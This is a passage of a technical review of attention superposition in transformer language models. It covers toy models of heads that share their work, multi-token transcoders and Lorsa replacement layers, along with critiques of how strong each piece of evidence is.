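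When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median was 0.27. So the suppression also occurs in ordinary text, but it depends on features that earlier heads have written, which a reader can't see from the words alone. Luger and colleagues think the suppression is only part of what the head does with places, and they couldn't separate it cleanly from the rest.

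## Toy models in which heads share their work

Attention superposition could explain why Luger and colleagues failed to isolate same-set suppression in a single head, since part of the behaviour might lie in other heads. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the attention units it uses. Researchers have therefore built toy models with tasks simple enough that they can write down what the heads need to do.

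### What counts as attention superposition

We can write an attention unit $u$ as an attention pattern $B^u$, which determines where it attends, and an OV matrix $V^u$, which determines what it moves. In the simplest layer, every unit would have its own head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attention superposition as departing from this in two ways, with one unit spread over several heads and one head containing several units.

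A layer can meet both of He, Wang and colleagues' conditions even if it has as many heads as units. For example, two heads might each do half of two jobs simply because training happened to produce that arrangement. The analogy with superposition in neurons also requires the layer to have more units than heads and to tolerate some interference to fit them all in. Several of the toy models meet the two conditions but not this stricter requirement.

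Other arrangements of heads are easy to confuse with attention superposition:

| Arrangement | What the heads do | What one head shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic head | one head does several complete jobs | several complete jobs |
| Redundant heads | several heads each do the same complete job | the job, but not its backups |
| Heads in sequence | a later head uses what an earlier head wrote | one complete step |
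| Additive heads | several heads give different reasons for one answer | one complete reason |
| Attention superposition | several heads each do part of several jobs | fragments of several jobs |

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe the additive case in *Summing Up the Facts*. They began studying how language models recall facts in the hope of finding attention superposition, but they mainly found separate mechanisms that each added some support for the right answer. They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if it is divisible by 2, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. The total is positive only if the number passes both tests, though each test makes sense on its own.

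Chughtai and colleagues also give an invented example of heads that don't make sense alone. Two heads have to produce answer A, B or C in the context of the same name. Head X is active in contexts A and B, and head Y in contexts A and C. Each entry lists the scores for the three answers in order:

| Context | Head X | Head Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, −2 | 1, −2, 2 | **2**, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, −2 | inactive | 1, **2**, −2 |
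| C | inactive | 1, −2, 2 | 1, −2, **2** |

The right answer always has the highest total, so two heads do three tasks. The drawback is a smaller margin in contexts B and C, where A comes a close second. In context A, head X alone would favour B, but head Y's output corrects this. Chughtai and colleagues ask, but have not tested, whether GPT-2 small's Name Movers and Negative Name Movers might together form a single unit of this kind, which would explain why some heads lower the logit of the right name.

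### Skip-trigrams and a mistaken count

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the first toy model of attention superposition in a preliminary note. The model uses skip-trigrams, written A … B → C, in which the next token should be C if A appeared earlier and the current token is B. Skip-trigrams such as "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay", which a single head mixes up, are OV-incoherent, meaning that they start with the same token but need different outputs.

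Anthropic researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible trigrams than heads, the models spread them across heads. In the example the researchers diagrammed, at least two heads helped encode each trigram. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

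At that point they did not know what algorithm the model used. They later worked one out for a simpler model with two heads, and described it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Suppose the rules are 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. One head, the predicting head, always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would follow if 0 had appeared. The other, the cancelling head, attends to 0 if it can find one and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the predicting head's output. With logit changes of 10, this gives:

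| Current token | 0 earlier in the text? | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +10 for "4" | nothing | +10 for "4" |
| 1 | no | +10 for "4" | −10 for "4" | 0 |
| 2 | yes | +10 for "5" | nothing | +10 for "5" |
| 2 | no | +10 for "5" | −10 for "5" | 0 |

When the sum is zero, every token is equally likely, which is the right prediction for random text. A third rule, such as 0 … 3 → 6, needs another entry in each OV matrix but not another head. Two heads can therefore handle many of these trigrams without any loss.

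The task needs only two operations, one that predicts as if 0 had appeared and one that cancels that prediction unless 0 actually appeared, so two heads can perform one each. The earlier interpretation had counted every trigram as a separate unit, which made several trigrams in a few heads look like compression. Anthropic's researchers said they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example.

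The warning about isolated heads still holds. Someone who looked only at the predicting head would think the model had learned that 4 always follows 1. Ablation could also mislead a researcher who tested only prompts that contain 0. Removing the cancelling head changes nothing on those prompts, so the head would seem irrelevant, but on prompts without 0 its removal would make the model predict 4 after every 1.

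The trained models were also messier than the algorithm. Their heads divided the trigrams between them, so presumably each head predicted for some trigrams and cancelled for others, which would spread both operations across both heads. But swapping the heads' roles token by token would recover the clean version, so the two heads still perform only two operations.

Skip-trigrams may be the wrong unit of analysis even for one-layer models. A one-layer model with two heads can solve a task in which the answer depends on a combination of earlier tokens, but no single earlier token changes the odds of the answer. Each skip-trigram uses only one earlier token, so none can help with this task.

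### Separating the trigrams with gates

Other researchers tried to undo this kind of sharing with a gated attention block. They train a new attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the original layer's outputs. Each head has a gate for every pair of positions, which multiplies its attention weight. Leaving out bias terms, the gate is

$$g_{qk} = \min\big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ (W_{QG}\,x_q)^\top (W_{KG}\,x_k)\big)\big)$$

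where $W_{QG}$ and $W_{KG}$ are learned matrices. The training objective adds a penalty when several heads have open gates for the same pair of positions. This is the 0.6-norm of the gates across heads, $\big(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\big)^{1/0.6}$. A single open gate costs 1, while two half-open gates cost about 1.6, so the penalty favours giving each pair of positions to one head. The researchers also fix the lengths of the value and output weights. Otherwise the block could avoid the penalty by shrinking its gates and enlarging its outputs.

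In their main test, a one-layer model with four heads had learned five OV-incoherent trigrams. Single heads encoded four of them, but the fifth relied on all four heads. The gated block, which had eight heads, encoded each trigram in a single head. The method also worked on the two other trained models they report and on models whose weights they had set by hand so that heads shared a trigram.

Their test for which heads encode a trigram is fairly narrow. They count a head if the model still ranks the right completion first after they zero any combination of the other heads. In the two-head algorithm, the predicting head would pass this test for every trigram, although it depends on the cancelling head to prevent false predictions on other prompts. The test therefore doesn't detect the cancellation that makes these models hard to interpret.

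The gates also allow a different solution. An ordinary head has to attend somewhere, so the two-head algorithm needs a second head to cancel unwanted output. A gated head can switch off, so it can attend from 1 to 0, write "4", and do nothing in every other case. The block might learn one trigram per head regardless of how the original model worked, because training only requires it to match the original's outputs. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not work out the mechanisms of their trained models.

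The researchers say the method doesn't yet address sharing across layers, and they left language models to future work. The method also needs at least as many heads as there are attention units, and nobody knows how many attention units a language model has. One reader who liked the approach thought it might be too specific to skip-trigrams.

### Heads that use what they don't attend to

A different toy model, called OV-coherent, removes the ambiguity about the query by always answering at the token 0. Its inputs are sequences of the numbers 0 to 11, where 1 to 4 are signals and the rest are noise. Each sequence contains two signals, which may be the same, and the model has to identify which of the ten possible unordered pairs the sequence contains. This is difficult because what a head should write about one signal depends on the other signal, which the head may not be attending to.

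A one-layer model with two heads of width 5 learned to do this perfectly. Each head had a strict order of preference and attended almost entirely to the highest signal on its list:

- Head 0 preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

Because the second order reverses the first, the two heads attend to different signals whenever the signals differ. Each head also draws on the preferences themselves. If head 0 attends to 3, there can't be a 2 in the sequence, since it would have attended to the 2 instead. It can then raise the logits of all the pairs that contain 3 except the pair with 2. For the signals 3 and 4, a simplified version looks like this:

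| Possible answer | Head 0, attending to 3 | Head 1, attending to 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | +1 | +1 | **+2** |
| 3 and 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| the other five pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For all ten pairs, only the right answer gets support from both heads, because head 0 rules out partners higher in its own order and head 1 rules out partners lower in that order. The trained heads followed this scheme only roughly, and head 0's outputs were messier than head 1's.

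Neither head identifies the pair by itself unless it attends to the last signal on its list. The example also shows how a head can convey information about a token it doesn't attend to.

A commenter on the post that introduced the model objected that this isn't superposition either, because one head could do the whole task. It would attend equally to both signals, and its OV matrix would give 3 points to the pair that repeats the attended number and 2 points to each other pair that contains it. With the signals 3 and 4, the right pair gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, "3 and 3" and "4 and 4" get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. With two 3s, the right pair gets 6 and no other pair gets more than 4. Averaging over the two positions halves these scores but doesn't change their order. The head needs a width of at least 4 to tell the four signals apart.

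Superposition requires more sparse items than there are dimensions or components to hold them, but this model had plenty of room, with two heads of width 5. The commenter's broader point was that a model can distribute a computation over several parts for other reasons, such as correcting errors. One of the researchers replied that the post had been sloppy about this and that they now largely agreed with the commenter.

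The researcher also pointed out that two heads of width 1 could still solve the task perfectly, which is harder to explain with the simple method. Two heads of width 4 or more still shared the work, although either could have done it alone. This makes it harder to infer superposition from shared work in a language model, since training may spread a job over several heads even when one would be enough. The experiment did not vary how often signals appeared, so it doesn't show how sharing depends on sparsity.

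Narrow heads sometimes used a different scheme, in which both heads attended to the same signals in different proportions. The researchers saw this scheme only at widths below 3 and found it much harder to interpret.

### Five units in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that avoids the problem of counting units by specifying them in advance. The procedure has four steps:

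1. Generate random OV matrices for five attention units, with most entries zero, and keep them fixed.
2. For each sample, generate random residual vectors at several positions and a random attention pattern for each unit. The patterns are also mostly zero.
3. Apply the five units to the residual vectors and set negative results to zero. This is the target output.
4. Train a model with only two heads to reproduce the target. Each head's attention pattern is a weighted mixture of the five true patterns, and its OV matrix is a mixture of the five true OV matrices with the same weights.

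The ten mixing weights are all that the model learns. If $m_{hu}$ is the weight of unit $u$ in head $h$, the output at position $q$, before negative values become zero, is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\sum_k \Big(\sum_u m_{hu} B^u_{qk}\Big)\Big(\sum_v m_{hv} V^v\Big) x_k = \sum_{u,v} (\mathbf{m}_u \cdot \mathbf{m}_v) \sum_k B^u_{qk}\, V^v x_k$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_u$ is a vector in the plane whose two entries are unit $u$'s weights in the two heads. The terms with $u = v$ are the five true units. The others are interference, in which the layer attends where one unit would attend but moves what another unit would move. Two units don't interfere if their vectors are at right angles, but a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

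Training kept all five units, although it could have kept two and dropped the other three. Anthropic's researchers describe the resulting geometry as strongly reminiscent of their earlier work on feature superposition, where features often formed regular shapes. If the five units were represented by arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, each would have an interference coefficient of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

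Coefficients that large are tolerable only because the interference terms are not always active. A term contributes only when unit $u$ attends to a token for which unit $v$'s OV matrix produces a nonzero output. This is less common and affects fewer entries of the output when the OV matrices are sparse, whereas with dense matrices unit $v$ adds unwanted output almost every time unit $u$ attends. This probably explains why superposition tended not to appear with dense OV matrices.

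This is the clearest toy example of attention superposition in the strict sense, but the researchers built much of it in by hand, including the five units. The attention patterns are random inputs, not computed from queries and keys through a softmax, so the content of the residual vectors doesn't affect where the heads attend. The mixing weights can be negative, which would allow negative attention that a softmax can't produce. The model therefore doesn't show that a real head could compute such a mixed pattern from its own query and key weights. Jermyn and colleagues later mixed patterns in the same way in multi-token transcoders, and they treat the transcoders' performance on a language model as an indirect test of the toy model.

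### Two tasks, three heads

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a complete attention layer, including its queries and keys. Each prompt contains 40 examples, each with several input numbers and an answer equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples to predict the answer for a new input.

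With a single task, the heads divide into positive and negative ones. A positive head attends more to examples whose inputs resemble the new one. If the scores are small, its softmax weight on example $\ell$ is about $(1 + z_\ell)/40$, where $z_\ell$ is the example's similarity to the new input relative to the average. A negative head does the opposite, with weights of about $(1 - z_\ell)/40$. Subtracting the negative head's output from the positive head's leaves each example's answer with a weight of about $2z_\ell/40$, which is proportional to its relative similarity. This is close to one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting the task's weights.

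He, Pan and colleagues then gave the model two tasks with six input numbers. The first answer depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. With four heads, the model used a separate pair of heads, one positive and one negative, for each task. With two heads, it used the same pair for both tasks and used all six inputs for each answer, including the two that were irrelevant to it.

With three heads, every head contributed to both answers, and one head acted as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second. These made-up numbers have the same pattern of signs as the trained model:

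| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to inputs 1–2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Response to inputs 3–4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response to inputs 5–6 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to answer 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution to answer 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

To find how much a group of inputs affects an answer, multiply the two rows head by head and add the results. For inputs 1–2 and answer 1, this gives $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$. For inputs 5–6 and answer 1, it gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the contributions from these irrelevant inputs cancel out. In the other four combinations, relevant inputs also get 3 and irrelevant ones get 0.

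He, Pan and colleagues call this superposition, and head 3 would be impossible to interpret alone. But the tasks don't interfere when the heads are summed, and the researchers found that the three heads implement the same estimator as four. For the constant part of the softmax weights to cancel, the heads' contributions to each answer must sum to zero. That leaves three heads with two independent directions, one for each task. Three heads are therefore enough, at least in this approximation, and as with the skip-trigrams, they share the work without being overloaded.

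By the same count, five sufficiently different tasks would need six heads, and heads would have to compromise only if there were fewer than six. He, Pan and colleagues tested sharing only with two tasks and three heads, and repeated training runs gave different arrangements. They expect larger cases to be more complex and entangled.

### When sharing pays

In these models, sharing seems most useful when there are more units than heads and the units rarely interfere with one another. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives constructions that divide the matching of queries and keys among heads to reduce interference when the model's vectors have few dimensions. According to its theory, many small heads are better than a few large ones, until each head becomes too narrow to do its share of the matching.

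However, a model can use superposition inside a single head instead of sharing work across heads. Franco and colleagues trained a toy model to match more pairs of features than one head has dimensions. The head kept the most important pairs separate and put all the least important ones on its weakest singular direction, which made them indistinguishable. A full language model might similarly merge its rare attention units within one head rather than distribute them over several.

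Heads may learn to share work even when nobody designs them to. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a small transformer trained to learn from its context. Its second-layer heads never attended fully to the correct token, levelling off at an average weight of about 0.8, and their effects did not simply add up. The paper suggests that the heads may be in superposition but calls the evidence preliminary. Redundancy could also explain why the effects don't add up.

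Toy models can't settle how common sharing is in language models, because that depends on how many units those models have and how sparse the units are. He, Wang and colleagues report that about a quarter of the units they extracted from a language model extend over several heads, but they also ask why induction mostly stays in single heads while other units do not, a contrast no toy model has yet reproduced. The skip-trigram mistake also makes any such count hard to trust, because Anthropic's researchers mistook two operations for a larger number of units even though they had written the task themselves and could inspect every weight.

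## Replacement attention layers compared with single heads

Researchers have trained replacement attention layers to look for computation spread across heads in real language models. A replacement layer learns to imitate an existing layer using many small parts, each meant to be one attention unit. If every unit sits inside a single head, parts restricted to one head should imitate the layer about as well as parts that can draw on several.

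Most of the evidence comes from two groups. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic described their attempts at replacement attention layers in a 2025 note, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. He, Wang and colleagues introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) the same year.

### A wide layer that was hard to train

Jermyn and colleagues first tried the most direct approach. They trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. The penalty had to put unrelated jobs into separate heads without breaking up a complicated job that belongs together. For each head they used

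$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

A small example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose every singular value is 1. One head that holds two unrelated skip-trigrams needs two dimensions for matching and two for output, so its penalty is $(2 \times 2)^\beta = 4^\beta$. Two separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, so splitting gives a lower total if $\beta$ is above ½. Induction is different because any match can go with any copied content. With two dimensions for each, a single head again has a penalty of $4^\beta$. If two heads divide the copying between them, each still needs both matching dimensions, and the total is $2 \times 2^\beta$. This is more than $4^\beta$ whenever $\beta$ is below 1, so the penalty favors keeping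 induction in one head.

Some heads in the trained layers implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they had not found a good way to train the layer. They had trouble running large numbers of heads efficiently, many settings to choose, and no single measure for comparing versions. They still think the approach could work, though not easily. Because poor training is the most likely cause, the messy results are weak evidence about whether real attention layers divide into such units.

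### Multi-token transcoders

They then tried something simpler. A multi-token transcoder (MTC) takes the attention patterns from the real layer and learns how to combine them. It has three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual vector at each position $k$ and computes an activation $a_i(k)$ for each feature $i$, much as an SAE does.
2. Each feature moves its activations between positions using its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads. The sum also includes an extra pattern in which every position attends only to itself.
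3. A decoder multiplies the activation that arrives at each position by the feature's output direction $d_i$, and adds up the results.

Leaving out constants, the output at position $q$ is

$$\hat y_q = \sum_i d_i \sum_{k \le q} \Big( m_{i0}\,\delta_{qk} + \sum_h m_{ih}\, A^h_{qk} \Big)\, a_i(k)$$

Here $m_{ih}$ is feature $i$'s loading on head $h$, and $\delta_{qk}$ is 1 if $q = k$ and 0 otherwise. The loadings are fixed after training, so each feature uses the same mixture of heads on every text. The five-unit toy model mixed its patterns in the same way.

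Loadings can be negative. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If the two weights are 1 and −1, the feature outputs $a_i(q) - a_i(q-1)$, which is zero while a property stays the same and positive where it begins. They aren't sure what the model uses this for, but suggest it could be like edge detection in images, which finds where brightness changes.

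In MTCs with 100,000 features trained on an 18-layer transformer, many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as a 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where a repeating pattern in code breaks. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its output changes sign where the negation occurs. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and several often had almost identical loadings.

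In one version, the MTC predicted the residual stream after the whole layer, including the MLP. Many of its features attended only to the current token, as expected. But a few such features also appeared when the MTC predicted only the attention output, so attention heads seem to do some computation without moving information between tokens.

### Binding each feature to one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs that keep only the largest loading for each feature. These single-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse, more often attending between tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the pattern of the feature's other examples.

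Jermyn and colleagues describe this result as a moderate update towards attention superposition, although the summary of their note calls the evidence significant.

The free version should do better in any case, because the single-head version is a special case of it with all but one loading set to zero. Only the size of the gap is informative, and part of the gap could have other causes. For example, a single-head feature can't subtract the previous token from the current one, because that takes two attention patterns.

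Redundant heads would also widen the gap. Suppose two induction heads have different but overlapping patterns, like the pair in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. A free feature can add the two patterns together. The single-head version needs one feature for each head to reproduce their combined output, so its L0 doubles, even though each head performs induction on its own.

To separate these explanations, one could build a control layer in which every unit has its own head, train both kinds of MTC on it, and measure how much the free version still gains. If it gained little there, a factor of two to four on a real layer would be much stronger evidence. Jermyn and colleagues don't report such a test.

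Redundancy doesn't explain the unrelated tokens as well. They look more like the interference that sharing caused in the five-unit toy model. Other heads in the real layer may cancel the unwanted output, and a feature tied to one head can't represent that cancellation. This reading is plausible, but it is based on researchers' impressions of the features they inspected.

### Where to attend and what to move

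An MTC learns its features and how they move between tokens at the same time. If the two were independent in the model, one could send ordinary SAE features from the residual stream through the heads without losing anything. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with two comparisons.

In the first, they sent each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text, then compared the results by eye with MTC features on the same texts. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner. The set-up didn't clearly favor either side, since the SAE features could switch heads from text to text, while the MTC features could combine several heads in a fixed mixture. They consider this weak evidence that where attention goes and what information it moves are coupled.

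The second comparison used an encoder trained purely as an SAE, with an attached decoder that moved each feature through a single head. The decoder's errors could not change the encoder, so the features never adapted to attention. They were substantially harder to interpret than the features of either kind of MTC, and many attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings. This version had a somewhat lower error than an ordinary single-head MTC when very few features were active and errors were large. Otherwise, it did about as well or substantially worse.

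Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two conditions are probably coupled and recommend studying them together. This advice seems sound, but the second comparison has another possible explanation. An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream uses some of its features for information that this layer never moves. It would therefore imitate the layer less well even if the model kept where it attends entirely separate from what it moves.

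They also looked at how much information a unit moves. A skip-trigram needs only one output direction, while an induction unit needs many because it copies many different tokens. Each MTC feature has one output direction, so a unit with many output directions should appear as a cluster of features with the same loadings. When they clustered the loadings with k-means, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law across many orders of magnitude in the number of clusters, rather than forming the many small clusters and few large ones they had expected.

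They now think that attention units form a continuum rather than distinct narrow and wide types. But cluster size is a poor measure of dimension. For example, the GELU-2L dictionary had hundreds of induction features for individual tokens, most of them written by one head with a limited number of dimensions. The power law may partly reflect how finely a dictionary divides common and rare behaviours.

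### One dictionary for two layers

Each MTC covers a single layer, so it can't find a unit that spans several. To look for such units, Jermyn and colleagues used attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the joined value vectors of several heads. They trained one on layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together, choosing these layers because their induction heads were the clearest.

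The two-layer dictionary needed about half as many active features as the two separate dictionaries combined to reach the same error. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Clustering its features by head again gave a smooth range of sizes, so the earlier result probably wasn't caused by looking at one layer at a time.

Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. The result directly shows that the two layers' values are strongly correlated. If a repeated phrase activates an induction feature in each layer, the separate dictionaries need two active features and the joint dictionary needs only one, whether the layers share a computation or each do all of it. Each layer could plausibly do the whole computation, since Kamath and colleagues found that later heads can take over from silenced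 ones.

Some of the joint two-layer dictionary's advantage may also come from how they combined the errors of the two separate dictionaries. They added the two errors and divided by $\sqrt 2$. If normalised error means the share of the variance that a dictionary misses, two dictionaries that each miss 20% also miss 20% of the combined variance, but the formula gives 28%.

They found less practical benefit from adding attention features to attribution graphs. SAEs trained on attention outputs showed the layer and position where attention had acted, but their features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. A cross-layer version gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and slightly simpler graphs. They take this as some further evidence for sharing across layers.

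None of these methods explains why the heads attend where they do. An MTC takes its attention patterns from the original layer, and Anthropic tried to explain those patterns with QK diagonalization. Lorsa learns its own queries and keys.

### Lorsa

Lorsa replaces an attention layer with one that has thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at each token. The heads come in groups that share query and key weights. For head $i$ in group $g$, He, Wang and colleagues compute the output at position $q$ as follows:

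1. The group's query and key weights produce an attention pattern $A^g$ through an ordinary softmax.
2. The head reads a single number from each position, $v_i(k) = w_v^i \cdot x_k$, and averages these numbers using the pattern: $z_i(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A^g_{qk}\, v_i(k)$.
3. The layer keeps the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i(q)$ and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each remaining head adds $z_i(q)\, w_o^i$ to the output, where $w_o^i$ is its one output direction.

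A Lorsa module is trained to minimise the difference between its output and that of the real attention layer. One module was trained for every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 million tokens of text for each model.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
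| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Query-key dimensions | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Output dimensions per head | 64 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

Lorsa is sparser than the original attention layer in Pythia, even though it has 64 active heads instead of 12. Each original head outputs 64 numbers, so describing what the layer moves to a token takes 768 numbers with the original heads and 64 with Lorsa.

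A Lorsa head's activation is a sum of contributions from the positions it attended to. He et al. call the list of these contributions the head's z pattern. The z pattern resembles direct feature attribution, except that it involves only one attention pattern instead of combining those of several heads.

Using these tools, the researchers found Lorsa versions of induction heads, successor heads, Name Movers, copy-suppression heads and heads that attend to the first token by default. Many were narrower than the heads they resembled. One did induction only for last names, and another only for the word "you". In Llama, some Lorsa heads attended from every later token in a passage back to words about one topic, such as the presidency, which may help the model stay on topic.

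The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper adds subtoken induction heads, which match characters rather than whole tokens. In an example from an online summary of that version, "Marion" has appeared as a single token and the text now contains a separate token "M", so the head can predict "arion". Ordinary induction would fail here because "M" has not occurred before as its own token.

To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from its strongest examples, then use the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other texts. They compared 100 Lorsa heads with 100 SAE features in each of Pythia's 12 layers. One test covered the tokens on which a unit was active, and the other the tokens from which it drew information. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other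 15. By this measure, Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as SAE features of the same layers. But a unit can be easy to describe even if it is an artifact of training and corresponds to nothing in the original model.

### Six units for 36 + 62

The most detailed example comes from Llama's arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found six Lorsa heads in layers 15 and 16 that carry information about the two numbers to the final position. Each responds to a simple condition:

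| Number | First condition | Second condition | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | lies between 27 and 43 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | lies between 55 and 99 | lies between 38 and 63 | ends in 2 |

No single condition identifies the number, but only 36 meets all three in the first row and only 62 meets all three in the second. Each head can be interpreted on its own and contributes part of the evidence, like the additive heads that Chughtai et al. found in factual recall. He et al. also found SAE features with very similar conditions, so the result doesn't depend on Lorsa's architecture.

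The six heads fetch the numbers, but the example doesn't show how the model adds them or how the work was divided among the original heads. By itself, then, it isn't evidence of attention superposition.

One head responds in additions when the second number ends in 2, in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2, and in divisions when the second number is exactly 2. A similar head for numbers ending in 4 is highly active on a football team's "4-4-2 formation" in ordinary text.

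### How many heads make up a unit

If attention superposition is common, many Lorsa heads should combine the work of several original heads. He and colleagues tested this on all the Lorsa heads they had trained for Pythia-160M. They divided each original head's output among the output directions of the Lorsa heads. These directions aren't at right angles, so they used an oblique projection, which allows for the overlap. They averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens, then counted how many original heads it took to supply more than 90% of each Lorsa head:

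| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

According to the appendix that contains these figures, roughly half of the Lorsa heads are superpositions of several original heads. The main text cites the same appendix but gives the share as about 25%. That would match either the heads that need exactly two original heads or those that need three or more, but not the two groups combined.

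Later versions don't seem to resolve the discrepancy. The public record lists only one version of the preprint by He and colleagues, from 29 April 2025. The conference version's abstract mentions the comparison with original heads but gives no number, and the online summary still gives about 25%. The appendix's figure of one half is better to use because it comes with a definition and a full distribution.

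Whether a Lorsa head counts as spread over several original heads depends on the cutoff. One that gets 89% of its output from one original head and 11% from another counts as spread over two, but with a cutoff of 80% it would count as coming from one. The projection measures only what the heads write. Attention heads often write into overlapping parts of the residual stream, so an original head can contribute to a Lorsa head's output direction while doing a different job.

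The Lorsa head for "you" illustrates the difficulty. It draws about equally on two original heads, L5H0 and L5H7. He and colleagues list both among Pythia's five most prominent induction heads, so each may perform the whole function by itself, which would make them redundant rather than superposed. The example also fits poorly with their remark that induction mostly stays in single heads.

Some of their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They list polysemantic heads as a sign of superposition, but a head can have several jobs without sharing any of them with other heads. They also say that the survey of GPT-2 small failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads, which is not what the survey concluded.

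### Units that share a pattern

The 6,000 Lorsa heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 attention patterns because each group of 64 heads shares the same query and key weights. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary attention head with a sparsity constraint on each of its output dimensions. The heads in a group often have related functions, but in some groups the functions have no clear connection.

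When unrelated units share an attention pattern, the pattern can combine their reasons for attending, as a polysemantic head's pattern does. A unit's z pattern can hide this because it multiplies each attention weight by a value. A token that receives attention because of another unit in the group won't appear in this unit's z pattern if its value for this unit is near zero.

Ideally, every unit would have its own small query-key matrix. He et al. tried using fewer than 64 query-key dimensions in Pythia. They held the number of parameters constant by letting fewer heads share each pattern, so halving the dimensions doubled the number of patterns. The extra patterns did not make up for the lost dimensions, and errors rose sharply at both context lengths they tested, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

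The geometry of matching explains part of this. With one dimension, each query and key is a single number and the score is their product. A positive query always gives its highest score to the largest key, and a negative query to the smallest, so only two keys can ever get the highest score, however many there are. That is too few for an induction head, which has to find "Potter" after "Harry" and do the same for thousands of other words.

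In two dimensions, the keys can lie around a circle, and each scores highest when the query points in its direction. But with 60 evenly spaced keys, the second-highest score is only about 0.5% lower than the highest, so the vectors would have to be very long for the head to attend much more to the best match. With more dimensions, the keys can be farther apart.

Several narrow heads can't simply combine to act as one wide head, because each has its own softmax. If two matches add $a$ and $b$ to a token's score in the same head, they multiply its attention weight by $e^{a+b}$ before normalisation, so a token that meets both conditions can get much more attention than the others. Two separate heads each attend to every token that meets their own condition, and the layer adds their outputs.

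He and colleagues suggest that attention units may need several dimensions for matching. Their suggestion fits the lexical subspaces that Lee and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why the errors rose sharply just below 64 dimensions, the size of the original heads. A simple explanation is that each Lorsa pattern largely reproduces that of one original head, covering all of that head's jobs. Lorsa also did much worse when it had fewer patterns than the original layer had heads, which fits this explanation.

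They checked whether Lorsa merely copies the original patterns by training it in three ways:

| Query and key weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Original weights at the start, then trained | 11.2% |
| Original weights throughout | 12.4% |

When the query and key weights stay fixed at their original values, every Lorsa head has to use the attention pattern of one original head, and the layer still captures 87.6% of the variance. Training the weights adds only about one percentage point. He and colleagues conclude that training finds something the original weights lack, but if most units needed a mixture of patterns, fixing the weights should have reduced the captured variance by more.

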